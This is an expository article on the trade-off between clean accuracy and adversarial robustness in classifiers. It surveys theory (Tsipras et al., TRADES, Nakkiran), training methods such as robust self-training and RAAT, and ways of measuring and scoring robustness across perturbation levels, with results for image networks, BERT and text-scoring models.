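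The trade-off comes from the 5% of inputs on which x₁ is wrong. On those inputs, only features that a small perturbation can reverse point to the right answer. A classifier that relies on these features enough to get those inputs right becomes vulnerable to attack on the other 95%. If x₁ were always right, one rule would be perfect on both clean and attacked inputs.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove how training affects the accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard kind of linear classifier, in this setting. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes both equal to p. A linear classifier that they trained adversarially to tell handwritten fives from sevens behaved similarly. It put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold that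 depended on ε.

The loss of clean accuracy in their image networks does not seem to come from leaving clean images out of adversarial training. When they made half of each CIFAR-10 batch clean at ε = 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. If the missing clean images were the only cause, adding them back should have lowered robust accuracy much less.

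### TRADES: choosing a point on the trade-off

Any failure under attack has one of two causes. Either the model misclassified the clean input already, or it classified the input correctly but the decision boundary lies within reach of the attack. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as an identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

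Natural error is one minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but an attacker can push across the decision boundary. At ε = 0.015 in the example above, the classifier that averages the weak features has a natural error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 6.55%. The classifier that uses only x₁ has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error.

Clean error plus β times boundary error gives a single score for comparing the two rules. The weak-feature rule scores 0.13 + 6.55β and the x₁ rule scores 5, so the x₁ rule scores lower once β exceeds about 0.74. At β = 1 the score equals the robust error.

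Neither error has a useful gradient, because each one jumps when a prediction flips. The training method that Zhang and colleagues call TRADES therefore minimises smooth stand-ins. In the form common for many classes, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's prediction from its prediction on the clean image, and minimizing it pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues set the balance between the two terms with a parameter λ, and later papers write β for 1/λ. Basic adversarial training has no such parameter, since it uses only the loss on attacked images. The second term doesn't use the label y, so a network can also train on it with unlabelled images.

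A large β is risky because a network that gives every image the same answer makes the second term of the TRADES loss zero. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which a constant answer is the more robust choice. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates in stripes of width ε. The perfect rule has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a stripe of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A rule that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. As β goes from zero to infinity, the solution of the TRADES problem changes from the perfect rule to the constant one.

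TRADES therefore lets an engineer choose a compromise between clean accuracy and robustness, but it assumes that the two conflict. A method based on TRADES was the winner among about 2,000 entries in a 2018 competition on adversarial attacks and defences.

### Whether real classes lie far enough apart

The classes touch in the stripes example and overlap in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. If the classes in a real problem are at least 2ε apart, clean accuracy and robustness to perturbations of size up to ε no longer conflict. The rule that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member achieves both. If x is a clean input of class y and x′ is within ε of it, then x′ is at most ε from class y, because x belongs to that class, and at least 2ε − ε = ε from any other class. The rule is therefore correct on every clean and every attacked input, except possibly for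 ties at exactly ε.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove a version of this result. They also measure the ℓ∞ distance between the closest pair of training images with different labels in each of four standard image datasets.

| Images | Usual ε | Distance needed (2ε) | Closest pair of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
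| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The figure for house numbers excludes three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. The ImageNet subset also contained a few duplicates and very noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off and that it is not inherent in these problems.

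The theorem of Yang and colleagues covers every image a class could contain, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset, a difference they acknowledge. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows how much this can matter. If 60,000 inputs are drawn from it with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, two of them lie within 4 of each other in the ℓ∞ norm only if all 10,000 of their weak features differ by less than 4, which has a probability below one in 10²⁰. Almost certainly, none of the 1.8 billion pairs is that close. Resisting an attack of size 0.06 requires a separation of only 0.12, so the classes in this sample look more than thirty times as far apart as they need to be. Yet the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits a classifier with 99% clean accuracy to at most 19% accuracy under that attack.

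Large distances between samples are normal when inputs have thousands of features, because a big difference in one feature is enough to make the distance large. The measurement rules out one obstacle, nearly identical images of different classes in the data, but the classes could still overlap in a way that no sample of ordinary size would reveal. The nearest-class rule has a related weakness in practice, because applying it requires knowing everything a class could contain, and a training set provides only scattered examples.

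Yang and colleagues also found that the networks that resisted attacks best, including those trained adversarially or with TRADES, were much more accurate on their training images than on test images, both clean and attacked. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed that gap for TRADES and raised its accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise to new data, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

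### Classifiers too simple to be robust

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a problem where only simple classifiers face the trade-off. Each of n features equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and a linear classifier predicts the sign of their sum. With n = 40,000, the sum averages 800 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 200, so clean accuracy is above 99.99%. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.03 toward the wrong label shifts the sum by 1,200, and accuracy falls to about 2%.

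A linear rule can protect itself by using fewer features. If it reads a single feature, no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer, but it is right only 51% of the time. For rules that add up any chosen subset of the features, Nakkiran proves that

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some constant γ that does not depend on n. As the clean error of such a rule goes to zero, its robust error goes to one.

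A slightly more complex rule avoids this problem. It rounds every feature to +1 or −1 before adding them, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and its accuracy under attack is the same 99.99%. Rounding works because the features take only two values, which are far apart. The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues can take any real value, so rounding cannot undo a shift of 0.06.

Rounding takes little computation, but robustness can also require a great deal of it. In Nakkiran's other construction, the input is a string of bits z and one extra number, either 0 or ε, that reveals the label. The label is g(z), and g is so hard to compute that no program running in less than exponential time does noticeably better than guessing. An ordinary classifier reads the extra number and is always right. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g from z. A perfect robust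 classifier exists, but it would be far too slow to use.

Even if a network has enough capacity to represent a robust classifier, training may not find it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tests this on artificial data with simple features, where the two classes alternate in five bands, and more complex ones, with seven bands. Beyond a certain ε, a classifier must use both kinds of feature to get every attacked input right. Such classifiers exist, but wide networks adversarially trained at those levels had 50% accuracy, no better than chance. At smaller ε, the networks resisted attacks but used only the simple features.

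Tests on images partly support the capacity argument. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that networks able to fit more complex functions tended to be more robust to most attacks, including four that follow the gradient of the loss. Simpler functions sometimes did better against Pixle, an attack that uses only the network's output scores.

Nakkiran argues that a robust and accurate classifier for photographs should exist, since people seem to be one. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks exploit fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision is also subject to the trade-off and gives no evidence that it can be avoided.

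### Too little data

A third explanation is that when many models fit a small dataset, robust training selects a worse one than ordinary training does. For example, suppose y = 10x₁ + 10x₃, and the only labelled example is the input (0, 0, 1) with y = 10. The attacker may move an input any distance along the direction (1, 1, −1), which never changes the true y, since 10 − 10 = 0. A linear model has three weights, and many choices of them fit the one example. Suppose training selects the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares, as it often does.

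Ordinary training gives the weights (0, 0, 10). Robust training also requires the answer 10 at every attacked position, which forces the first two weights to add up to 10, and the smallest such choice is (5, 5, 10). Suppose new inputs have independent features with mean zero, and that x₁ has variance 0.1 and x₂ has variance 1. The mean squared error is then 0.1 × 10² = 10 for the ordinary fit and 0.1 × 5² + 1 × 5² = 27.5 for the robust fit. The robust fit correctly learns that the first two weights add up to 10, but it does worse on clean inputs because it puts a weight of 5 on x₂, which varies a lot and is unrelated to y.

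Unlabelled inputs help because they show that x₂ varies far more than x₁. They let us choose, among the fits that resist the attack, the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary fit. Its weights are about (9.1, 0.9, 10), and its error is 0.91, far below the errors of the other two fits.

This is the idea behind robust self-training. An ordinary model trained on the labelled data labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and robust training then uses both sets. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that the method removes the trade-off in linear regression, where its clean error is no higher than that of ordinary training and its robust error is the lowest possible and equal to its clean error. On CIFAR-10, with extra unlabelled images from the larger Tiny Images dataset, the method lowered both clean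 and robust error compared with plain adversarial training, regardless of the number of labelled images. That comparison does not show how much clean accuracy was still lost relative to ordinary training.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, and it reduced clean accuracy only as the training set grew.

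The two results may describe the same relationship at different training set sizes. With very little data, attacked images are useful as extra training data. With more data, ordinary training learns to use fragile patterns and becomes more accurate on clean images than robust training. With still more, robust training may catch up as far as the problem allows. A dataset of 50,000 images is probably too small for that.

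### How far the best classifier moves as ε grows

Two theorems from October 2026 describe that end point, where data and capacity are unlimited.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study problems with two classes and place no limit on the classifier. A classifier is any region of the input space, and it assigns the inputs inside to one class and those outside to the other. Let A₀ be the region with the best clean accuracy, and A_ε a region with the best robust accuracy at ε. The theorem bounds the Hausdorff distance between them, the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other, within any bounded part of the space:

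$$\text{distance}(A_\varepsilon, A_0)\le \begin{cases} C\,\varepsilon & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ is smooth}\\ C\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if it may have corners}\end{cases}$$

It assumes that the gap between the two classes' probabilities grows at least in proportion to an input's distance from the boundary.

The one-feature example with unequal classes from the previous section fits the smooth case. Its best cut-off for clean inputs was −1.10. An attack of size ε in effect moves the class means from ±1 to ±(1 − ε), so the best cut-off becomes −1.10/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1 it is −1.22, and clean accuracy falls by 0.05 points. At ε = 0.2 it is −1.37, and clean accuracy falls by 0.24 points. The cut-off moves roughly in proportion to ε, but the drop in accuracy grows roughly with the square of ε, because the inputs that change sides are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

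The bound goes to zero with ε, but it is compatible with the result of Tsipras and colleagues because the constant C depends on the data. In the smooth case, C typically grows in proportion to the number of features. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the loss was also tiny at first, 0.06 points at ε = 0.015, and reached 5 points at 0.03. (The bound does not strictly apply to this example, because it requires smooth densities and x₁ takes only two values.) The loss depends on how ε compares with the scale on which the useful evidence varies, and for fragile features that scale is very small. The type of classifier does not explain the difference between the results, because the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues on clean and robust accuracy covers every classifier, although the introduction by Morris and colleagues describes the earlier result as one about linear classifiers.

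For finite data, Morris and colleagues prove a similar bound if the number of samples exceeds roughly (1/ε)^(kd), with k between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, this threshold has about 6,900 digits even at k = 1.5. Their theorem shows where the best robust classifier lies, but gives no reason to expect a network trained on 50,000 images to be near it.

Kumano takes the opposite approach, fixing ε and asking when the loss of clean accuracy is exactly zero. The model is a transformer with a simplified linear form of attention. It receives labelled examples of a new classification task, followed by a point to classify, and answers with its weights unchanged. Each task has two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ up to a random rotation, and the attacker's perturbations are bounded in ℓ2 norm.

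Training the transformer adversarially, with unlimited tasks and unlimited examples per task, leads to the most robust classifier for every new task. That classifier's clean accuracy falls short of the best possible by a fixed amount unless ε = 0 or r = 1, the case from the previous section in which every direction that helps tell the classes apart has the same variance.

For the two-feature example from the previous section, where r = 2, the theorem's formulas give the size of the loss. The most robust weights have the form (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ introduced there, and τ solves

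$$\tau\,\big\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\big\|_2 = \text{the attacker's } \ell_2 \text{ limit}$$

For a limit of 0.5, τ is about 0.67. The fine feature then gets three quarters of the coarse feature's weight, down from 120 times its weight without an attacker. The resulting rule has a robust accuracy of 72.6% and a clean accuracy of 88.9%, compared with below 0.01% and almost 100% for the clean rule. For a limit of 0.25, the loss of clean accuracy is too small to notice, because the limit is less than the distance of 0.3 between zero and each of the fine feature's class means.

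A larger model could not recover those 11 points, because the linear rule is the most robust classifier for this problem. More capacity helps only until the transformer can represent that rule, and r layers are enough for that.

Robustness also takes more training examples than clean accuracy. Kumano considers problems whose class means lie at a distance of order √d from zero, with an attacker whose perturbations can almost reach the midpoint between them. When d is large, a single labelled example brings the clean error within any fixed margin of its optimum, but doing the same for the robust error takes a number of examples proportional to √d.

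### A training method that recovers part of the loss

If clean and robust accuracy can rise together, standard adversarial training has not yet reached the best available compromise. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows a modest improvement of this kind. It examines training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack of size 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size. Changing the strength of the attack on these images during training hardly affected the final robustness, but a suitably reduced attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images seriously reduced robustness.

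Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller fixed perturbation for images close to the boundary. It also makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping and flipping, then attacks both and blends the results. An added loss term encourages the network's prediction for this blend to match the same blend of its predictions for the two versions before the attack. This encourages the network's internal response to change gradually as the perturbation grows.

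Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and averaged three runs. The table compares RAAT with plain adversarial training of ResNet-18, a fairly small image network.

| Images | Plain: clean | Plain: robust | RAAT: clean | RAAT: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 25.02% | 58.53% | 25.65% |
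| Tiny ImageNet | 46.32% | 17.07% | 46.77% | 17.88% |

Clean and robust accuracy both improve on all three datasets. But ordinary training reaches about 95% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the gain of 0.77 points recovers only a small part of a loss of about 12 points. On a larger network, clean accuracy rose by 0.05 points, well within the variation between runs. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison with ResNet-18, TRADES had 79.67% clean and 47.62% robust accuracy, so RAAT kept four more points of clean accuracy at about the same robustness.

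### What more data and more capacity can remove

More data can remove the loss of accuracy that comes from training on too few examples. Some of the added data can be unlabeled, because the part of robust training that keeps predictions steady under attack doesn't need labels. Robust accuracy can require many times as many examples as clean accuracy.

When a model loses accuracy because it is too simple to express a robust rule, more capacity can remove the loss, as in Nakkiran's problem, where the robust rule uses rounding. But training must also find the rule. In the experiments with banded features, adversarial training missed a perfect rule that the network could represent, though a different training method might find it. Where a robust rule takes exponential time to compute, no practical amount of capacity is enough.

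Neither of them removes the loss when, for some inputs, the attacker can reverse all the evidence for the right answer. This happens in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues whenever p is below 1, and in Kumano's whenever r is at least 2. The remaining options are to defend against a smaller ε or to collect inputs that contain more robust evidence. In the example with 10,000 weak features, a second reliable feature that always agreed with the label would end the conflict, but a million more training examples would not reduce it.

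For photographs, nobody has established how much of the loss is of this last kind. It can't be determined from the distances between images, for the reason given above, or from people's ability to recognise attacked images. The gains from RAAT, dropout and unlabelled images show that at least some of the loss comes from the training method and the data. If the loss kept shrinking as the dataset and the network grew together, that would suggest these causes dominate, while levelling off above zero would point to fragile evidence.

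## Measuring what robustness costs across perturbation levels

However much of the accuracy loss on photographs is unavoidable, an engineer can measure how large the loss is for a particular network design. The procedure is the same for random noise and for attacks:

1. Write down the band and, if usage records or a customer supply it, the test distribution p.
2. Pick a few levels that cover the band, including zero and the top, and train a specialist at each one with the same design, data and schedule. The specialist for level zero is an ordinary network with no defence.
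3. Test every network at every level, on the same images and with the same attack or the same number of noise draws.
4. Put the accuracies in a matrix with one row per network and one column per test level. The diagonal is the specialist curve, and subtracting a network's row from it gives that network's gaps.

Five levels take five training runs and 25 tests. After that, each new network adds one row.

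### The specialist matrix

Hou and Liu computed such a matrix for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using ℓ∞ levels of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Their test attack was 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Trained at | Test 0 | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 4 | Test 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.09%** | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 93.09% | **86.80%** | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
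| 2 | 91.11% | 85.81% | **79.28%** | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | **65.51%** | 36.57% |
| 8 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | **43.10%** |

Adversarial training at just 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.00 points and raises accuracy by 28.94 points at 1/255 and 67.86 points at 2/255. Later increases in the training perturbation lose more clean accuracy and gain less robustness. Going from 4/255 to 8/255, for example, lowers clean accuracy by another 4.44 points and raises accuracy at 8/255 by 6.53 points. The network trained at 4/255 falls short of the specialist curve by 6.58 points on clean inputs, 2.88 at 1/255, 0.67 at 2/255, 0 at 4/255 and 6.53 at 8/255, so it is about equally far from the curve at both ends of the band.

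The diagonal holds the highest number in every column except the one for 4/255, where the network trained at 8/255 is ahead by 0.20 points. Hou and Liu repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, for a total of six matrices and 30 columns. The network trained at the tested level scores highest in 24 of the columns. In each of the other six, the network trained at the next level up is ahead by 0.20 to 1.59 points.

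A lead of 0.20 points is 20 of the 10,000 test images and may be chance. But all six exceptions favor networks trained above the test level, which suggests that training slightly above it sometimes helps, perhaps because networks resist attacks on their training images better than attacks on new ones. No exception occurs at 8/255, but none could have, because Hou and Liu trained no network above that level. It is therefore worth training one extra specialist above the top of the band, and using the highest number in each column as the standard even when it is off the diagonal.

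The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. For ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, it is 11.02 points on CIFAR-10, 19.80 on CIFAR-100 and 8.90 on Tiny ImageNet.

Scionis and colleagues use a stricter standard called the defence frontier. For each image, they find the network in a pool that takes the largest perturbation to fool, then build an accuracy curve from those distances. The frontier is at least as high as the best single network at every perturbation level because it can use a different network for each image. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, the best of 20 defences has an accuracy curve whose area is 87.7% of the frontier's. No one could deploy the frontier, and it can rise when someone adds a network to the pool, so it is more useful for ranking published defences than for measuring the trade-off in one design.

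### Four scores and the models they favour

Choosing between rows of the matrix usually means reducing each row to one number. There are four common ways to do this:

- The average under p weights each level's accuracy by how often the level occurs.
- The worst-level score is the lowest accuracy in the band.
- The largest gap is the greatest distance below the specialist curve.
- Relative area under the curve is the area under the network's accuracy curve divided by the area under the specialist curve.

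Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) introduce relative area in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, which studies networks that run on analog chips, where random noise disturbs the activations. They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise from σ = 0.1 to 3.0. Relative area rose from 37.9% for the network trained at σ = 0.1 to 84.7% for the one trained at 1.9, then fell to 83.7% for the one trained at 2.1. They treat the specialist curve as an upper bound, but the exceptions above show that this is only approximately true.

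The area for each row of Hou and Liu's matrix is the area under the straight lines joining its five points. The specialist curve has an area of 536.0, in percentage points times steps of 1/255, and the network trained at 8/255 has 519.4, so its relative area is 96.9%. The table shows all four scores, with the average under two choices of p, one with equal shares of the five levels and the other with 80% clean inputs and 5% at each other level.

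| Trained at | Average, equal shares | Average, 80% clean | Worst level | Largest gap | Relative area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.4% | 79.4% | 0.0% | 70.3 | 22.2% |
| 1 | 65.6% | **86.2%** | 20.5% | 22.6 | 82.6% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 85.6% | 28.7% | 14.4 | 91.8% |
| 4 | **70.6%** | 84.0% | 36.6% | **6.6** | 96.2% |
| 8 | 69.8% | 80.5% | **43.1%** | 11.0 | **96.9%** |

Which of three networks ranks first depends on the score. For worst-case perturbations, accuracy never rises as the perturbation grows, so the worst-level score equals accuracy at the top of the band. It doesn't reflect the rest of the row, including an 11-point loss on clean images. It suits cases where the attacker always uses the full allowance. With random noise, accuracy can be lowest anywhere in the band, so the worst-level score is more informative.

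The specialists don't affect how relative area ranks the networks, because every network's area is divided by the same number. Relative area is the average accuracy when every level in the band is equally likely, rescaled to make results on easy and hard datasets easier to compare. It disagrees with the equal-shares average here because three of the five test levels lie in the range from 0 to 2/255, and those three get 60% of the weight under equal shares but only 37.5% under the area.

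Of the four, only the largest gap produces a ranking that depends on the specialist curve. It suits an engineer who doesn't know p and wants to avoid doing much worse than necessary at any level. But it depends on a single entry of the matrix, so one badly trained specialist can change the result.

Every score also depends on where the band ends. If the band stops at 2/255, the network trained at 1/255 has the highest relative area, at 98.7%, and the one trained at 8/255 has 92.1%. If it stops at 4/255, the networks trained at 2/255 and 4/255 tie at 97.8%. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) similarly criticizes an older area score for covering the whole curve above the accuracy of random guessing instead of the levels expected in the planned application. Scores also depend on where the band starts. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*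 (2026) averages accuracy over attacks from ε = 0.05 to 0.35, so the average excludes clean accuracy.

Whether clean accuracy should count depends on what the area is used for. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against comparing areas across models with different clean accuracies, but it is about measuring the strength of attacks, and images that the model already got wrong shouldn't count as an attack's successes. When choosing a network, those images should count as errors like any others.

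Scionis and colleagues found that the rankings of published models also change with ε. They ranked defences by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten attack sizes. Of 20 defences on CIFAR-10, 17 moved by at least five places under ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two places under ℓ∞ attacks.

### Choosing by the share of attacked inputs

Suppose that a share q of inputs arrives with an attack of size 8/255 and the rest are clean. A network with clean accuracy c, and accuracy r at 8/255, then has an overall accuracy of

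$$(1-q)\,c + q\,r$$

Take two networks, the second of which has lower clean accuracy by Δc and higher accuracy under attack by Δr. They are equally good when (1 − q)Δc = qΔr, so the second is better once q exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta c+\Delta r}$$

Compared with the ordinary network, the one trained at 1/255 loses 2.00 points of clean accuracy and gains 20.50 under attack, so it is better overall once more than q* = 2.00/22.50 = 8.9% of inputs are attacked. The thresholds for moving on to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 are 19.5%, 24.8% and 40.5%. Each network is the best choice from its own threshold up to the next, and the ordinary network is best below 8.9%. An engineer who expects one input in ten to carry an attack of size 8/255 would get 5.9 points more overall accuracy by training at 1/255 than at 8/255.

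Near a threshold, the choice of training noise hardly matters. At q = 20%, the networks trained at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 all have an overall accuracy between 78.1% and 78.6%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network and 75.9% for the one trained at 8/255.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake on an attacked input is k times as serious as one on a clean input, q becomes kq/(1 − q + kq). With k = 5, a 5% share of attacked inputs is weighted as 20.8%, and the best choice changes from the ordinary network to the one trained at 2/255.

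Hou and Liu also tested the same networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of full size, and with AutoAttack, which is much stronger than either FGSM or PGD. The accuracy of the network trained at 8/255 under an attack of that size is 52.39% with FGSM, 43.10% with PGD and 31.29% with AutoAttack. The choice of attack moves the thresholds a long way:

| Test attack | Trained at 0 is best up to | Trained at 1 | Trained at 2 | Trained at 4 |
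|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.6% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 59.4% |
| PGD | 8.9% | 19.5% | 24.8% | 40.5% |
| AutoAttack | 18.1% | never best | 22.7% | 49.6% |

If 30% of inputs are attacked, an engineer who tests only with FGSM will pick the network trained at 1/255 and expect an overall accuracy of 78.7%. If the attacks are as strong as AutoAttack, the overall accuracy will be 67.3%, compared with 70.0% for the network trained at 4/255.

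### The loss across published models

Papers on robust models often leave out the ordinary network, which is the first row of the matrix. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) aims to provide this baseline for all 186 robust models in four tracks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. It compares only clean accuracy, so it shows the trade-off at perturbation level zero but not at higher levels.

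Some designs popular in robustness research have no published ordinary accuracy, so it is hard to find a fair ordinary network for comparison. Bunzel uses the figure for the same design where one exists, and otherwise uses a proxy, a related design with a known accuracy. For example, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for WideResNet-70-16. Of the 186 models, 90 have a direct match, 94 have a proxy and two have neither.

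| Benchmark | Robust models | Mean loss, direct and proxy matches | Mean loss, direct matches only | Mean loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) | 17.88 |

The mean loss of clean accuracy ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points compared with ordinary networks of the same or a related design. The larger losses in the last column reflect both robustness and differences between designs, since the best ordinary classifiers often use other architectures and sometimes far more data. At least three robust models beat their matched ordinary network, but none by more than 0.4 points.

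The 17.47-point loss for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the accuracy given for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The accuracy given for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 is 80.75%, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The mean over direct matches, 13.96 points, avoids this problem but covers only ten models.

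Other choices make the loss in clean accuracy look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track trained on extra data, which may raise their clean accuracy above what the standard training set would give. The ImageNet baselines come from an older training recipe, although weights from an improved one are available. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from papers and public code instead of retraining the networks, so differences in training affect the result. Hou and Liu avoided this by training every row of their matrix the same way, and their loss of 11.02 points on CIFAR-10 is larger than the benchmark's mean of 7.59.

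### Models that process text

The matrix can look quite different for text. Hou and Liu trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, to sort news articles by topic. The attack, TextFooler, replaces words with similar ones, and at higher levels the replacements can be further in meaning from the original words.

| Trained at | Clean | Test 0.1 | Test 0.3 | Test 0.5 | Test 0.7 | Test 0.9 |
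|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 82.0% | 40.0% | 17.3% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% | 39.3% | 16.3% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | **94.5%** | 87.0% | 45.9% | 19.4% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.3% | **87.1%** | 47.9% | 29.6% | 15.7% | 14.7% |
| 0.7 | 93.4% | 85.3% | 48.3% | 28.4% | 17.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.9 | 93.1% | 83.9% | **50.2%** | **33.9%** | **23.5%** | **23.3%** |

Here the bold entries mark the best network in each column, and only one of them is on the diagonal. The network trained at the highest level is best at four of the six test levels and loses only 1.1 points of clean accuracy. By the formula for q*, it is the best choice when more than about 12% of inputs are attacked at level 0.9. Its accuracy under such an attack is still only 23.3%, so the protection is limited.

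Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that adversarial training caused almost no loss of clean performance in language models that score texts. They trained retrievers and rerankers, which find and order search results, and reward models, which grade other models' answers. At medium strength, combining four kinds of adversarial training changed the average score on ordinary tasks from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers, from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers and from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models. Attacks that swap words using the model's gradients succeeded on 64.7% of the reward model's test cases, down from 95.3% before the training.

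Some of this good result comes from how they chose the strength. They meant medium strength to be the setting with the lowest loss on ordinary validation data, so it was unlikely to reduce ordinary performance much. The reward model with high-strength combined training had a higher ordinary loss than the one without adversarial training.

Gaining robustness seems to reduce ordinary performance more in models that generate text. Tamber and colleagues note that training these models against small shifts in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, often makes them more robust but somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) adds a penalty on the embedding matrix to this kind of training. In tests on six language models and six kinds of attack, this variant balanced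 usefulness with resistance to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers better than the standard method did.

### What spoils a measurement

A weak attack can only overstate robustness, and it does so by different amounts for different networks, so it can change rankings as well as scores. Hou and Liu's conditional network, which receives ε as an input, beats a network specialized for 8/255 by 2.06 points under PGD but loses to it by 6.01 points under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. On one ImageNet model, it left an accuracy of 20.3% under ℓ2 attacks of size 3.0, while a larger set of attacks by Scionis and colleagues lowered it to 15.5%. In text, Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training looked much more effective under a smaller attack search than under a larger one.

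A short attack can be enough to reject a defence. Scionis and colleagues give the example of a new defence whose curve, after an attack of 4,000 passes through the network, already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000 passes. A longer attack can only lower the new curve, so the engineer can reject the new defence with a third of the computation. If the new curve lies above the old one, the short attack is inconclusive. Scionis and colleagues use only attacks that follow gradients, which may also overrate a defence that hides its gradients.

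Badly trained specialists cause an error in the other direction, because they lower the specialist curve and make every other network's gap look smaller. A common cause is stopping at the wrong time. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks partway through and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Using the last checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights at the end of training, can lower accuracy under attack by many points. It is safer to use the checkpoint that does best under attack on a separate validation set, since choosing by test accuracy makes the result look too good.

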